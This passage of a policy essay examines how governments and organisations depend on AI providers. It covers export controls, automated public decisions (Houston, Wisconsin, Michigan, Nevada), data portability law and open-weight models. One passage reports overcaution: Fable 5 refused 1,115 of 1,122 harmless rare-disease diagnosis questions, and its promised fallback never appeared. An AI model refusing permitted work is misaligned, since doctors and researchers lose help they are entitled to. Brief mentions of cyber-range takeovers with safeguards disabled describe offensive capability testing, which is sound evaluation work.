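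Models have become much more capable since then. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

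Restrictions on closed models give defenders time only until freely downloadable models catch up. In July 2026 British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never gained full control, while the best closed models did for about half the flaws. On a simulated company network, it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so the results don't show what ordinary customers could get from them. Defenders with early access therefore had an advantage that summer, but Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the gap is narrowing.

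This protection puts the organisations left out at a disadvantage. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter during the June suspension asking the government to lift the restrictions. Large companies with approved access can search their own software for flaws, while smaller organisations with old systems and few security staff face the same attackers without that help. Woodward and Rogoyski make the same point about countries, which can fall behind in defence if another state's export decision cuts them off. Approved access also gives a company like JPMorganChase, which Schaefer lists among the early users of Mythos, an advantage over European banks that had no access.

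People with access to the general version are also affected, because its safeguards block harmless work. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) tested the model on 1,122 questions about diagnosing rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of them, whereas three other models refused none. Anthropic's documentation said that an older model, Opus 4.8, would handle blocked requests, but the researchers found no sign of this in the 1,945 refusals they recorded across all their tests. A doctor could avoid these refusals by choosing Opus 4.8 directly. A European bank without Mythos had no such substitute in June because, according to the US government, no other model on the market was as capable.

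## Decisions about local people through AI they cannot change

People appealing against the loss of unemployment benefit cannot switch to a different AI system, because the agency chose it and there is no other agency to claim from. Defendants cannot choose another court either, though a pupil's family might move to another school district, at considerable expense. By contrast, a doctor can pick another model when Fable 5 refuses a question, and a council can replace a chatbot when the contract ends.

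A public body can hand over control of decisions about local people without meaning to. It buys an AI system because it has a backlog or too few specialists. The system comes with settings, such as how much an old conviction counts or what belongs in a case summary, and if nobody questions them, they become policy without a vote. Staff who used to weigh the evidence now check the system's result, and as experienced colleagues leave, fewer people know how to decide a case unaided. Eventually the body can give no reason for a decision except the system's output, and it needs the supplier to change the rule behind that output.

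American courts examined parts of this sequence in three older systems, which relied on statistics or fixed rules rather than language models.

### Houston's teachers

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district judged teachers partly by a score called EVAAS, which the software company SAS calculated. The score compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the Texas average. In most of those years, pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in each of three school years, 20% to 25% of them left.

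In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas found that SAS kept its method for scoring teachers secret from both the district and the teachers. The district did not check the scores or pay anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than any teacher would get. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate a wrong score without paying to reanalyze every teacher, which might change all the other scores.

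The court let only one of the teachers' claims proceed, that they had no meaningful way to check scores that could cost them their jobs. It rejected their argument that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". It also left SAS's trade secrets protected, reasoning that if a secret method denies people a fair procedure, the public body has to give up the policy.

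The district then settled. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement by the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test. It also created a panel of staff and officials to discuss appraisals and paid $237,000 in legal costs. The local union's president said this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The district had already dropped SAS in 2016, although it told the court it might buy the same product again.

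### A defendant's risk score in Wisconsin

In 2012 Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, would not disclose how COMPAS weighed the factors. A defendant named Loomis could see the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history and the bar charts of his scores, but not how the answers produced the scores. He and the state could not agree on how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that being male raised the score, while the state said that the program compared men with other men.

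The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that judges could use COMPAS scores in sentencing. It noted that Loomis had been able to correct wrong answers and argue that other facts contradicted his score, and that the sentencing judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. But the court ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must not be the deciding factor in whether they can live safely under supervision. Reports containing a score must also warn judges that the tool's weighting of factors is secret, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may overstate the risk that minority offenders will reoffend.

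Those warnings changed what judges read, but they include no guidance on how far to adjust a score. A judge who knows that a score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction, can only ignore the warning or guess.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's supplier had much less control. FAST Enterprises wrote the code for MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits. But according to testimony in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the state agency alone controlled the rules. Under those rules, anyone who failed to answer a questionnaire within 10 days online, or 14 by post, was found to have committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even from people who indicated they had made an honest mistake.

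Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The following May, the agency put a questionnaire in her online account, and she didn't reply. A year later it demanded $34,475, of which $28,380 was a penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, which may have been careless but is hardly fraud. The questionnaire didn't give claimants the facts behind the allegation or warn them that silence would count against them. Many learned of the fraud finding only after the 30-day appeal period had ended.

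An initial state review of these cases found a 93% error rate (Michigan Public, *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*, 2017). A later review of 62,784 cases reversed 85% of the accusations (Michigan Building Trades, *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud*, 2017). By then some people had lost wages, tax refunds and homes (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

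Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm from AI: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it from happening again. Michigan eventually did all four, at very different speeds. It switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months. It then reviewed the old cases, refunded $20.8 million and passed a law against basing fraud findings solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. About 3,000 people waited until January 2024 for final approval of a further $20 million. The agency's supervisors avoided liability in 2023 because the claimants had not shown a breach of clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of the appeal ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

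Michigan's experience suggests that local control is not enough. The agency could have changed any of the rules, and it had written the harmful ones itself. Like Houston's teachers, its claimants could not contest a finding without knowing what it was based on.

### Language models draft the rulings and the notes

Nevada now uses a language model in the same area of government. When someone appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that a Google-run tool would soon read the evidence, look up the relevant law and draft the ruling, which the referee must approve. The state doesn't need claimants' consent to use the tool. An opinion column in the same publication described the tool as already in use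 and objected that claimants cannot opt out and may not know that a program drafted their ruling.

Under the contract, state workers must find the tool correct in at least nine cases out of ten. In 1,000 appeals, a tool that just met this standard would produce 100 wrong drafts. If referees caught three-quarters of them, 25 people would still receive a wrong ruling. Referees also make mistakes without the tool, so the state would have to measure their error rate in the same way to know whether the tool helps.

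It is also unclear how much time the tool saves. Officials said that it could produce a ruling in five minutes and that review would add 10 to 30. Each ruling would then take 15 to 35 minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without AI, so complicated appeals would get much faster but the simplest might get slower. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award application by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, reported decisions up to 75% faster. It was submitted months before the planned launch, so the figure presumably came from tests.

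British social workers use language models to write records on which people later base decisions. AI transcription tools turn recorded meetings into case notes, and 85 local authorities use them, reports CARE (2026), a Christian charity, in a summary of research by the Ada Lovelace Institute. The institute, which studies the social effects of technology, interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 authorities in England and Scotland in 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation. Many were glad of the time saved, but some official records contained false warnings of suicidal thoughts.

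Interviews cannot show how common such errors are, but even one could matter a great deal if, for example, officials relied on it years later to decide whether a parent could care for a child. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reported that interviewees disagreed about who was responsible for oversight. The risk may fall on social workers, who have no say in how the supplier's model summarises a meeting. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, in Professional Social Work Magazine, reported the institute's warning that inaccurate notes could have "professional or legal repercussions" for staff.

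### Utah's staged review

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and after that checks a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

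The first stage protects individual patients but is too small to reveal uncommon errors. Suppose each patient receives one prescription, one prescription in 100 is wrong, and the physician spots every mistake. The chance of seeing no mistakes among the first 100 patients is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Among 500 it is less than 1%. The weekly samples can catch a decline if the company later changes its model.

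| System | Who can change how it behaves | What the affected person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada benefit appeals | Google runs the model; the state agency tests it and decides whether to use it | Challenge the ruling in court, but not avoid the tool |
| Council transcription tools | The supplier, though a council can stop using the tool | Ask the council to correct the record, after finding the error |
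| Utah acne prescriptions | The company, within limits approved by the state | See a doctor instead |

The comparison somewhat favors Utah, since a wrong skin cream usually does less harm than a wrongful refusal of benefits. Utah's patients also have an exit option, which Nevada's claimants lack. But a staged review doesn't require a low-risk product. Nevada could require a second referee to decide the first few hundred appeals without seeing the draft, then compare the results.

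### Judgement that staff no longer practise

There is much less evidence that staff lose skill than that people struggle to contest these systems. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator who criticises the government's use of AI, predicted how it would happen: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that delegate more and more to AI. In the simulation, they lose the ability to recover their own judgement within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. The simulation assumes future AI far more capable than the tools in Nevada or Somerset, and Sahoo did not test the results on any real office.

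The older cases show how an organisation can make it harder for staff to exercise independent judgement. A consultant advised Michigan to have an examiner review each recommendation from MiDAS. The agency did not do this for its automatic findings. But even under the consultant's plan, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to reject a recommendation, though not to accept one. In Houston, teachers alleged that the district made supervisors align their classroom ratings with EVAAS scores. The district denied it, and the court did not resolve the dispute. If the teachers were right, the supervisors' ratings were no longer an independent check on the scores.

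Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with a risk tool in about 10% of cases and encouraged them to override it. Managers can use this expected rate as a baseline. If overrides fell to 1%, either the tool would have improved or staff would have stopped checking its scores. A manager could find out which by having experienced staff assess some cases without the score.

Nevada's department also recommends its tool for training new referees. They may learn the law faster that way, but they will mostly have read rulings rather than written them. Like Derby's removal of vacant posts, this lack of practice would make it harder to go back to working without AI.

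### The case for a central system

The Wisconsin Supreme Court gave the failings of local judgement as one reason to allow risk scores. Decisions about treatment or the length of supervision had often depended on a judge's intuition or an officer's usual practice, so two similar defendants could be treated differently because of who handled their cases. A shared system can at least apply the same test to both.

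AI can also help agencies make better use of scarce expertise. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) quotes the department's chief information officer as saying that referees need specialised legal knowledge and that the state had too few of them for its backlog. A late ruling harms someone with no wages, even if it is correct. In social work, Parker, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, thinks transcription could give staff considerably more time with the people in their care (*Scribe and prejudice*, 2026). According to Somerset Council, which uses the transcription tool Magic Notes, the tool's supplier puts the possible savings at £1 billion a year across the UK. This is a seller's estimate, but a council could still save money even if it is much too high.

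An opaque score can still have some value. One of the Houston teachers' own experts agreed that EVAAS correlated with effectiveness, if effectiveness meant raising test results. The district could have used the score to decide which classrooms to visit, even though it was a poor basis for dismissing someone.

A central system repeats its mistakes in every similar case, as Michigan's MiDAS did, but its records can make those mistakes easier to find and reverse than separate errors by hundreds of caseworkers. MiDAS put the word "batch" beside each step it took automatically. In one claimant's case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud finding, yet the file showed "batch" steps seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

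### Reasons and appeals

Appeals work best when people can see what they are contesting. Houston's teachers stopped dismissals based on untestable scores, while Loomis won only written warnings for future cases. In Michigan, many claimants missed the deadline because they did not know there was anything to appeal.

COMPAS gave Loomis scores without an explanation of the weighting, but Nevada's tool uses a language model to write a ruling, so a claimant can check whether it cites the right law and describes the evidence correctly. In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and overlooked documents, faults that the department says it has fixed. A language model can also write persuasive reasons for a wrong result, and those reasons may not reflect how it reached the result. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that legal standards for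 giving reasons and reviewing decisions still assume a human official. In Nevada a human referee signs the ruling, but the signature does not show how carefully the referee read the draft.

### Audits, settings and the power to stop

Nevada's contract shows that a buyer's right to test a system can delay its use. The state approved the deal in August 2024, and the tool was still not in use 19 months later, largely because it was not accurate enough. Houston had no comparable check on SAS. But an accuracy clause gives rights to the agency, not to the people whose cases the agency decides, and a test on old appeals is little evidence of how well a replacement model will perform. Fortune (2024) reported that the contract also bars Google from using the data to train its model for other purposes. This protects claimants' privacy but gives them no influence over the rulings.

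Public bodies can stop using automated systems, and some have. Michigan switched off its automatic findings, Houston ended its contract, and Nevada abandoned a separate AI project for invoicing because it did not deliver the promised benefits. Correcting a single fault is harder in a language model than in a system of written rules. Michigan could have deleted the rule about unanswered questionnaires and left the rest of MiDAS alone. Nevada can change the tool's instructions or the documents supplied to it, but no single line in the model determines what it classifies as misconduct at work, so each change needs new tests.

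Legislators can act for people who have no contract, as Michigan's did after tens of thousands of false accusations. In Nevada, Senator Dina Neal's 2025 bill for much stronger state oversight of AI failed, and she plans to try again in 2027. Parents have gone to court instead. *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (Ortutay, December 2026) reports on a class action over Google's efforts to put AI tools into schools.

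### Public input to a model's rules

A few providers have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude models. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries and revised parts of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

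Both exercises led to small changes, and the companies decided which suggestions to adopt. The exercises also dealt with how a model should treat everyone, but a Nevada claimant is more likely to care how the tool treats a missed shift or a disputed resignation. The referee, the department and the state legislature are the people to persuade on those questions.

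## What makes an exit option usable

Nevada's officials and Derby's councillors cannot redesign the models behind their services, so much of their influence over a provider depends on whether they could leave it. A right to cancel the contract does not by itself make exit usable. The customer also needs an adequate alternative that does not depend on the same cloud company, chip supplier or government. It must be able to move its data, memory and settings in a form the new system can use, and to afford the move. It must also be able to tell when to leave, and to finish moving before the loss of the service does serious harm.

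### What a customer needs in order to leave

An alternative is adequate if it does the customer's own work acceptably, even if it is much less capable than the best model on sale. During the June 2026 suspension, an older model was enough for Willison's programming, but not for a European bank that wanted Mythos 5 to search its software for flaws. Public benchmarks are a poor guide to whether an alternative is adequate. A city, for example, has to test a second model itself to find out whether it gets the city's housing rules right in the languages residents write in.

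A backup provider is much more useful if it fails independently of the main one. Suppose that two providers are each down 1% of the time because of their own faults and another 1% because of their cloud. If they use separate clouds, both are down together about 0.04% of the time, or three and a half hours a year. If they share a cloud, both are down about 1% of the time, or nearly four days a year. Marciniak also counts the platform that distributes a product as a dependency, so two assistants that staff can open only inside the same office software are not independent either. Two providers subject to the same government can also be lost together. A second American provider would have kept a customer running during the June suspension, because the order named only Anthropic's models, but a broader order could have removed both.

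A customer that gets its records back may still be unable to use them. A file of 200,000 past conversations preserves what residents asked, but a new assistant also needs the approved answers, the links to the housing database and the rules for passing a caller to a person.

An exit option is usable only if the customer can afford the cost of switching in the year it falls due. In the earlier example, moving cost a council £60,000. Running the old and new systems side by side for three months would add £25,000 if the new one costs £100,000 a year, and the council would have to pay this before it saved anything. The council also has to be able to compare prices, which is difficult. Kurup (2026), in *What Inference Provider Lock-In Actually Looks Like in Production*, an article for the cloud company DigitalOcean, points out that providers charge by the token but divide text into tokens differently.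 Anthropic's newer models use about 30% more tokens than its older ones for the same text, so the same price per token means a bill about 30% higher.

Customers often can't see that a service has got worse, as the experiments with Google search showed. An organisation can partly make up for this by testing the model every week with a fixed set of questions, perhaps 300 past enquiries with answers that its own experts have approved. A falling score indicates a decline, and trying the same questions on a rival model shows whether it would do better. The tests can't catch faults that nobody thought to test for. Kurup rates automated tests of this kind as the most valuable protection against lock-in, ahead of any software for switching.

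### The time test

Suppose an organisation needs time *M* to switch, gets notice *N* before its service stops, and can work without the service for time *W*. Its exit is fast enough if

*M* ≤ *N* + *W*.

Suppose a city uses an AI system to sort benefit claims. Moving to another provider would take about 270 days, because the city would have to invite bids, connect the new system to its records, test it and retrain staff. Its staff can keep up by hand for three days before people start to miss payments. If the service stops without notice, the city has only those three days to make the move, which leaves it about 267 days short.

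Companies usually give notice when they retire a model. The periods that Kurup collected in July 2026 would shorten the gap without closing it.

| Notice of withdrawal | Days of notice | Days the city is short |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in June 2026 | 0 | 267 |
| Together.ai, for an upgrade within the same line of models | 3 | 264 |
| Anthropic | 60 | 207 |
| OpenAI, for generally available models | About 180 | 87 |

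Adapting to the same company's next model takes a customer much less than nine months, so 60 days may be enough. The shortfalls apply to a city that has to change provider, or would rather switch than upgrade.

Now suppose the city has already signed a contract with a second provider, copied its data there and tested the system on real claims, so that the second provider can take over in one day. Then 1 ≤ 0 + 3, and the city has two days to spare even with no notice. It still had to do most of the nine months' work, but did it while the first service was running.

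The city could also increase *W* by keeping enough trained staff to process urgent claims by hand. Six weeks of manual processing would be enough for a one-month migration but not for a nine-month one. The right amount of protection depends on the task. An office can do without a drafting assistant for months, so a standby for it would probably waste money.

The one-day figure assumes that the second provider has spare capacity. When a popular model fails, many customers turn to the same few rivals at once. Kurup notes that Anthropic has a separate error code for overload across all users, and that Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, warns customers that requests may fail even within their agreed limits. A city that wants its standby to work on such a day may have to pay extra to reserve capacity.

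### Legal rights to move

Europe's oldest right of this kind is in Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. It lets individuals obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a structured, machine-readable format and pass it to another company. The right applies where the company processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. The company normally has a month to respond. Britain kept the right after leaving the European Union.

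European data protection authorities interpret "provided" in Article 20 of the GDPR to include records of what a person did, but not conclusions the company drew. Chatbot users can therefore take their messages with them. Article 20 also covers an assistant's note that a user has diabetes if the user said so, but probably not its guess that the user worries about money. Article 15, a separate right of access, lets the user see the guess, though not necessarily in a format another assistant can load.

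Article 20 gives organisations no rights of their own, and it excludes data that a public body needs for its official tasks. A tenant who had discussed repairs with Derby's assistant for three years probably could not use Article 20 to take the record of those conversations elsewhere.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes stronger duties on a few very large platforms, which the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". Gatekeepers must give users free, continuous access to the data their activity generates, and let other companies collect it on a user's behalf. Business customers have a similar right. Gatekeepers also must not stop users from switching between applications that run on their platforms.

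On 8 December 2026 the Commission applied the DMA to cloud services for the first time, designating Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that both companies have six months to comply and risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The Commission found that proprietary technical features made the two clouds hard to leave, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*. The DMA lists cloud computing and virtual assistants among the services it can cover, but not AI models as such, so it is unclear how far the new duties extend to models that customers rent through Azure or Amazon. Kirkwood adds that an inquiry into how well the DMA suits cloud services is still open.

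The European Union's Data Act deals most directly with switching providers. Since 12 September 2025, it has let customers of a "data processing service", which broadly means a cloud service, start a switch and be required to give at most two months' notice. The old provider then has 30 days to complete the transition, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The old provider must help with the switch and keep the service running throughout. The customer can extend the transition once, for a period it considers more suitable, and has at least 30 days afterwards to retrieve its data.

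These terms would solve the city's problem if it left by choice, because it could extend the transition to nine months and keep its service. But the periods start with the customer's request, so they do not help a customer whose provider goes bankrupt or has to obey a government order the same evening. Britain's competition authority has also investigated the cloud market, but Derby cannot rely on the Act, which protects customers in the EU.

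From 12 January 2027 providers may not charge for the move, and until then they may charge only their costs. The ban removes only the part of the switching cost that a customer pays to its old provider. If that part were £5,000 of the council's £60,000, and the rest were staff time and testing, the most the provider could overcharge over three years would fall from £20,000 a year to about £18,300. Providers may still pass on the cost of transferring data between two services that a customer uses side by side, as the city does with its standby. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says they can also impose a penalty for ending a contract early if they disclosed it before the customer signed.

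Lawyers disagree about how strong the central right is. DLA Piper reads it as a right to end any contract the Act covers, including a fixed-term contract that predates the rules. Greenberg Traurig, in *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, considers it unsettled whether customers can end a fixed term early or can only have their data transferred. A transfer-only right would be much less useful to a city with four years left on its contract, since the city might have to pay both its old and new providers.

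It is also uncertain which AI services the Act covers. *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) called the position of "AI as a Service" unclear. The Act's definition refers to on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources, which describes a model behind an API quite well. It fits less well when a company builds an assistant on someone else's model, and Greenberg Traurig lists resellers and many software services among the disputed cases.

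The EU is already revising these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025. A June 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would exempt some contracts signed by 12 September 2025 from most of the switching rules. One exemption covers services that a provider has largely adapted to a single customer's needs, and the other covers services from small and medium-sized suppliers. Neither applies to basic infrastructure such as rented servers, and both keep the ban on switching charges. The draft would also expressly allow proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, provided they do not obstruct switching.

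None of this is law yet. National governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament expected to settle its own position in February, after which the two sides must negotiate a common text.

### Memory, prompts and tuned weights

Legislators wrote the Data Act with stored files and business software in mind. The Act defines exportable data as the inputs and outputs that a customer's use of a service generates, or helps to generate, except the provider's trade secrets and anything covered by its intellectual property rights.

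This definition easily covers prompts that the customer wrote, but it may not cover those the supplier wrote. If a supplier has spent three years refining the prompts for a council's assistant, the council could find that the supplier owns them, so it should specify ownership in the contract.

It is harder to say whether a customer can take an assistant's memory to another provider. The notes in it are outputs that the user's conversations helped generate, which suggests that the customer can take them. The law firm Taylor Wessing summarises portable material more narrowly, as essentially content the customer uploaded, which would exclude notes the assistant wrote. The Act's wording seems to favour the broader reading, though a provider might argue that how it organises memory is a trade secret.

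Customers can probably take back the examples they used to tune a model, but not the tuned weights. The weights combine the customer's data with the provider's model, and the Act doesn't require providers to hand over protected assets. Tuned weights may not work with another model anyway, so it is more practical to keep the examples and use them to tune the new model.

| | GDPR Article 20 | DMA, for designated services | Data Act, if it covers the AI service |
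|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | The user's own messages | Yes | Yes |
| An assistant's memory | Facts the user supplied, not inferences | Probably | Probably, apart from trade secrets |
| Prompts the customer wrote | Only personal data in them | Probably | Yes |
| Tuned weights | No | Probably not | Probably not, but the customer's examples are covered |

Two language models often answer the same question differently, and none of these laws guarantees that the new model will behave like the old one. The Data Act has a standard of "functional equivalence", under which a new service gives a materially comparable result for the same input, but only suppliers of basic infrastructure have to help customers reach it.

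### Interfaces and gateways

Many providers now accept requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so a developer can redirect an application by changing an address, an access key and a model name. Kurup calls this request format the only portable part of the system. Many applications, for example, need answers in a fixed template that other software can read, and providers handle this differently. OpenAI has a mode that always follows the template. Anthropic's equivalent can return an incomplete answer if it reaches its length limit, while Together.ai and Fireworks tell developers to repeat the template in the prompt. A program that reads benefit amounts from these answers could run without errors with one provider and fail occasionally with another.

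Error messages also differ between providers. OpenAI uses the same error code when customers send requests too quickly, which they can fix by waiting and trying again, and when they have used up their budget, which retrying won't fix. As a rule of thumb, Kurup expects a team with 40 prompts in use to need days or weeks to test and adjust them. A system that searches the customer's own documents may also need a new index, because different models convert text into numbers differently.

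The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and its main rivals later adopted, standardises how AI applications connect to the tools and records they use. With this standard, four assistants and ten council systems need one adapter each, or 14 in all, instead of the 40 separate connections they could need without it. A city that changes its model can keep the adapters for its tenancy database and repairs calendar. It still has to set up permissions again and check that the new model picks the right tool, because the protocol gives the model a description of each tool but doesn't ensure that it chooses well.

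Gateways such as OpenRouter move requests and billing between providers, and they can send a request to a second model when the first one fails. But the prompts are still tailored to the old model, and the gateway becomes one more company that can fail or change its terms. Kurup advises developers to use gateways for access, transport and logs, and to keep a separate version of each prompt for each provider. An organisation can also run gateway software itself, which removes the intermediary, but it must then maintain the software.

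### Moving an assistant's memory

People who switch assistants mostly transfer the old one's memory of them as text. ChatGPT users can download their conversations. Anthropic lets new Claude users paste in a list, written by their old assistant, of what it remembers about them. This transfers names, preferences and current projects in a few minutes, but not anything the old assistant omits. A short list also loses the context of each fact, such as whether the user mentioned a diet last week or three years ago.

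Users can't easily check such a list for gaps. Dorri and Zwick developed their theory for relationships in which the person can't reconstruct the full history without the assistant's help, and the export has the same problem. They recommend symmetric access to records, meaning that users can consult the history as fully as the company can. Someone who downloads their conversations every few months can compare them with the list, and still has them if the account closes without warning.

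### Rehearsing the switch

Failover means transferring work to a standby system when the main one stops. An organisation can't be confident that failover will work until it has rehearsed it. The city could block its access to the first provider on a quiet morning, time how long the second takes to start processing claims, and score the results with its test questions. It should also practise switching back, because the second system will have created records that the first one lacks.

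Rehearsals go out of date quickly, since both providers may replace their models within a year. Sending 5% of ordinary claims to the second provider year-round would reveal many problems earlier and keep some staff in practice. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and other financial firms to have tested plans for leaving the suppliers of their critical computer services. The law does not cover city governments, though a missed benefit payment can hurt a family as much as a failed bank transfer.

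### Objections to portability

Portability rules cost suppliers money and burden small ones most. The Council of the EU argues in its draft that reopening old contracts would particularly burden small suppliers, and that fixed terms help suppliers plan their finances and attract investment. In a draft opinion, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) accepted the need to reduce disproportionate burdens but warned that broad exemptions could weaken customers' rights and leave different services under different rules.

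The committee's warning matters for public bodies because a small supplier's customers can be just as locked in as a large one's. If an EU council had signed a contract like Derby's in 2023 with a small enough supplier, both proposed exemptions might apply, and Greenberg Traurig reads them as lasting for the life of the contract. Portability can also help small suppliers win customers from larger rivals. Limiting the exemptions to old contracts is a reasonable compromise because those contracts will gradually expire, but extending them to new contracts would be much harder to justify.

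Privacy is a more serious worry. With an export button, anyone who steals a user's password can download ten years of conversations. The conversations may contain other people's secrets, and the new provider may protect them less well. Companies can reduce these risks by checking the user's identity again, delaying large downloads and letting users choose what to move. The Data Act requires providers to keep data secure during the transfer and erase it after a successful switch, so a completed move should leave fewer copies than opening a second account. Identity checks and delays lengthen *M*, but a day's wait matters little to someone moving their chat history, and a city can arrange its authorisations in advance.

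Finally, a right to move, like the publishers' right to withdraw, can help people who never use it. People may seldom use either right. Hardly any publishers took up Google's new setting for withholding their content from AI answers, and few chatbot users are likely to read Article 20 before choosing an assistant. But if better portability halved the council's £60,000 cost of leaving, the most its provider could overcharge would fall from £20,000 a year to £10,000, even if the council never moved. American prices for toll-free calls fell in a similar way once businesses could keep their numbers when they changed carriers. The effect depends on the provider believing that its customer could leave, and it has little reason to believe that of a city that needs nine months to move and has never tested an alternative.

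## Open-weight, self-hosted and public models as alternatives

A second provider can raise its prices too, or receive the same government order as the first. A customer that has downloaded a model's weights has a copy that nobody can switch off remotely or replace with a version that behaves differently. If Derby's council had held the weights of GPT-4o, it could have kept using the model after Microsoft's retirement date.

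A customer who hosts an open-weight model has to supply everything except the weights. Amazon released its first open-weight language model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. The smallest version is a 626-gigabyte download, according to TrustList's catalogue entry *Ergo*. Eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold it, but with almost no memory left for residents' conversations. Using sixteen chips instead, at an assumed $2 an hour each, would cost about $280,000 a year, including the hours when nobody is using the model.

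Amazon also runs Ergo for customers, charging $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Derby's assistants handle about a million enquiries a year. If each enquiry used 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the bill would be about $6,500 a year. Running their own copy would be cheaper than renting only if more than forty councils of Derby's size shared the sixteen chips. Many open models are far smaller, though, and if one answered well enough, a council could run it on a single machine.

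A self-hosting customer also needs engineers to keep the system running and fix security flaws in the software around the model. Hardware can be an obstacle too. Amazon has optimised Ergo for its own chips, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it was unclear how easily other companies could run it at first. The customer's copy of a model doesn't improve by itself, and it won't reflect later changes in the law unless someone supplies them. The model's licence may also limit what the customer can do with it. The customer had no say in how the developer trained the model, and although it can train the model further on its own examples, it may never find out what the developer left out.

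### How an unused alternative restrains a provider

A council can benefit from an open model without using it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* points out that once the weights are public, any company with enough chips can offer the same model, so the cost of renting chips limits the price. A host that attracted customers with a low price would struggle to raise it later, because those customers could get the same model from another host.

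In the earlier example, a council could move to a closed rival that charged £100,000 a year, at a one-off cost of £60,000, or £20,000 a year over three years. Its provider could therefore charge up to £120,000 a year. A host then offers an open model for £70,000 a year. The council considers this model £15,000 a year worse, and moving to it would also cost £20,000 a year over three years. The provider's limit falls to £105,000 (70,000 + 15,000 + 20,000), although the council hasn't moved. If the open model were £40,000 a year worse, the total would be £130,000, so the closed rival would still set the limit at £120,000.

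DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, put this kind of pressure on American companies. Its API cost about one twenty-seventh as much per token as OpenAI's o1-preview. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that American laboratories responded partly by publishing open-weight models of their own. Use of closed models still kept growing. Their providers also sell reliable capacity, bundled products and contracts that customers trust, which a rival can't match with good weights alone. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its capacity and it had to pause new subscriptions.

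### How far behind the open models are

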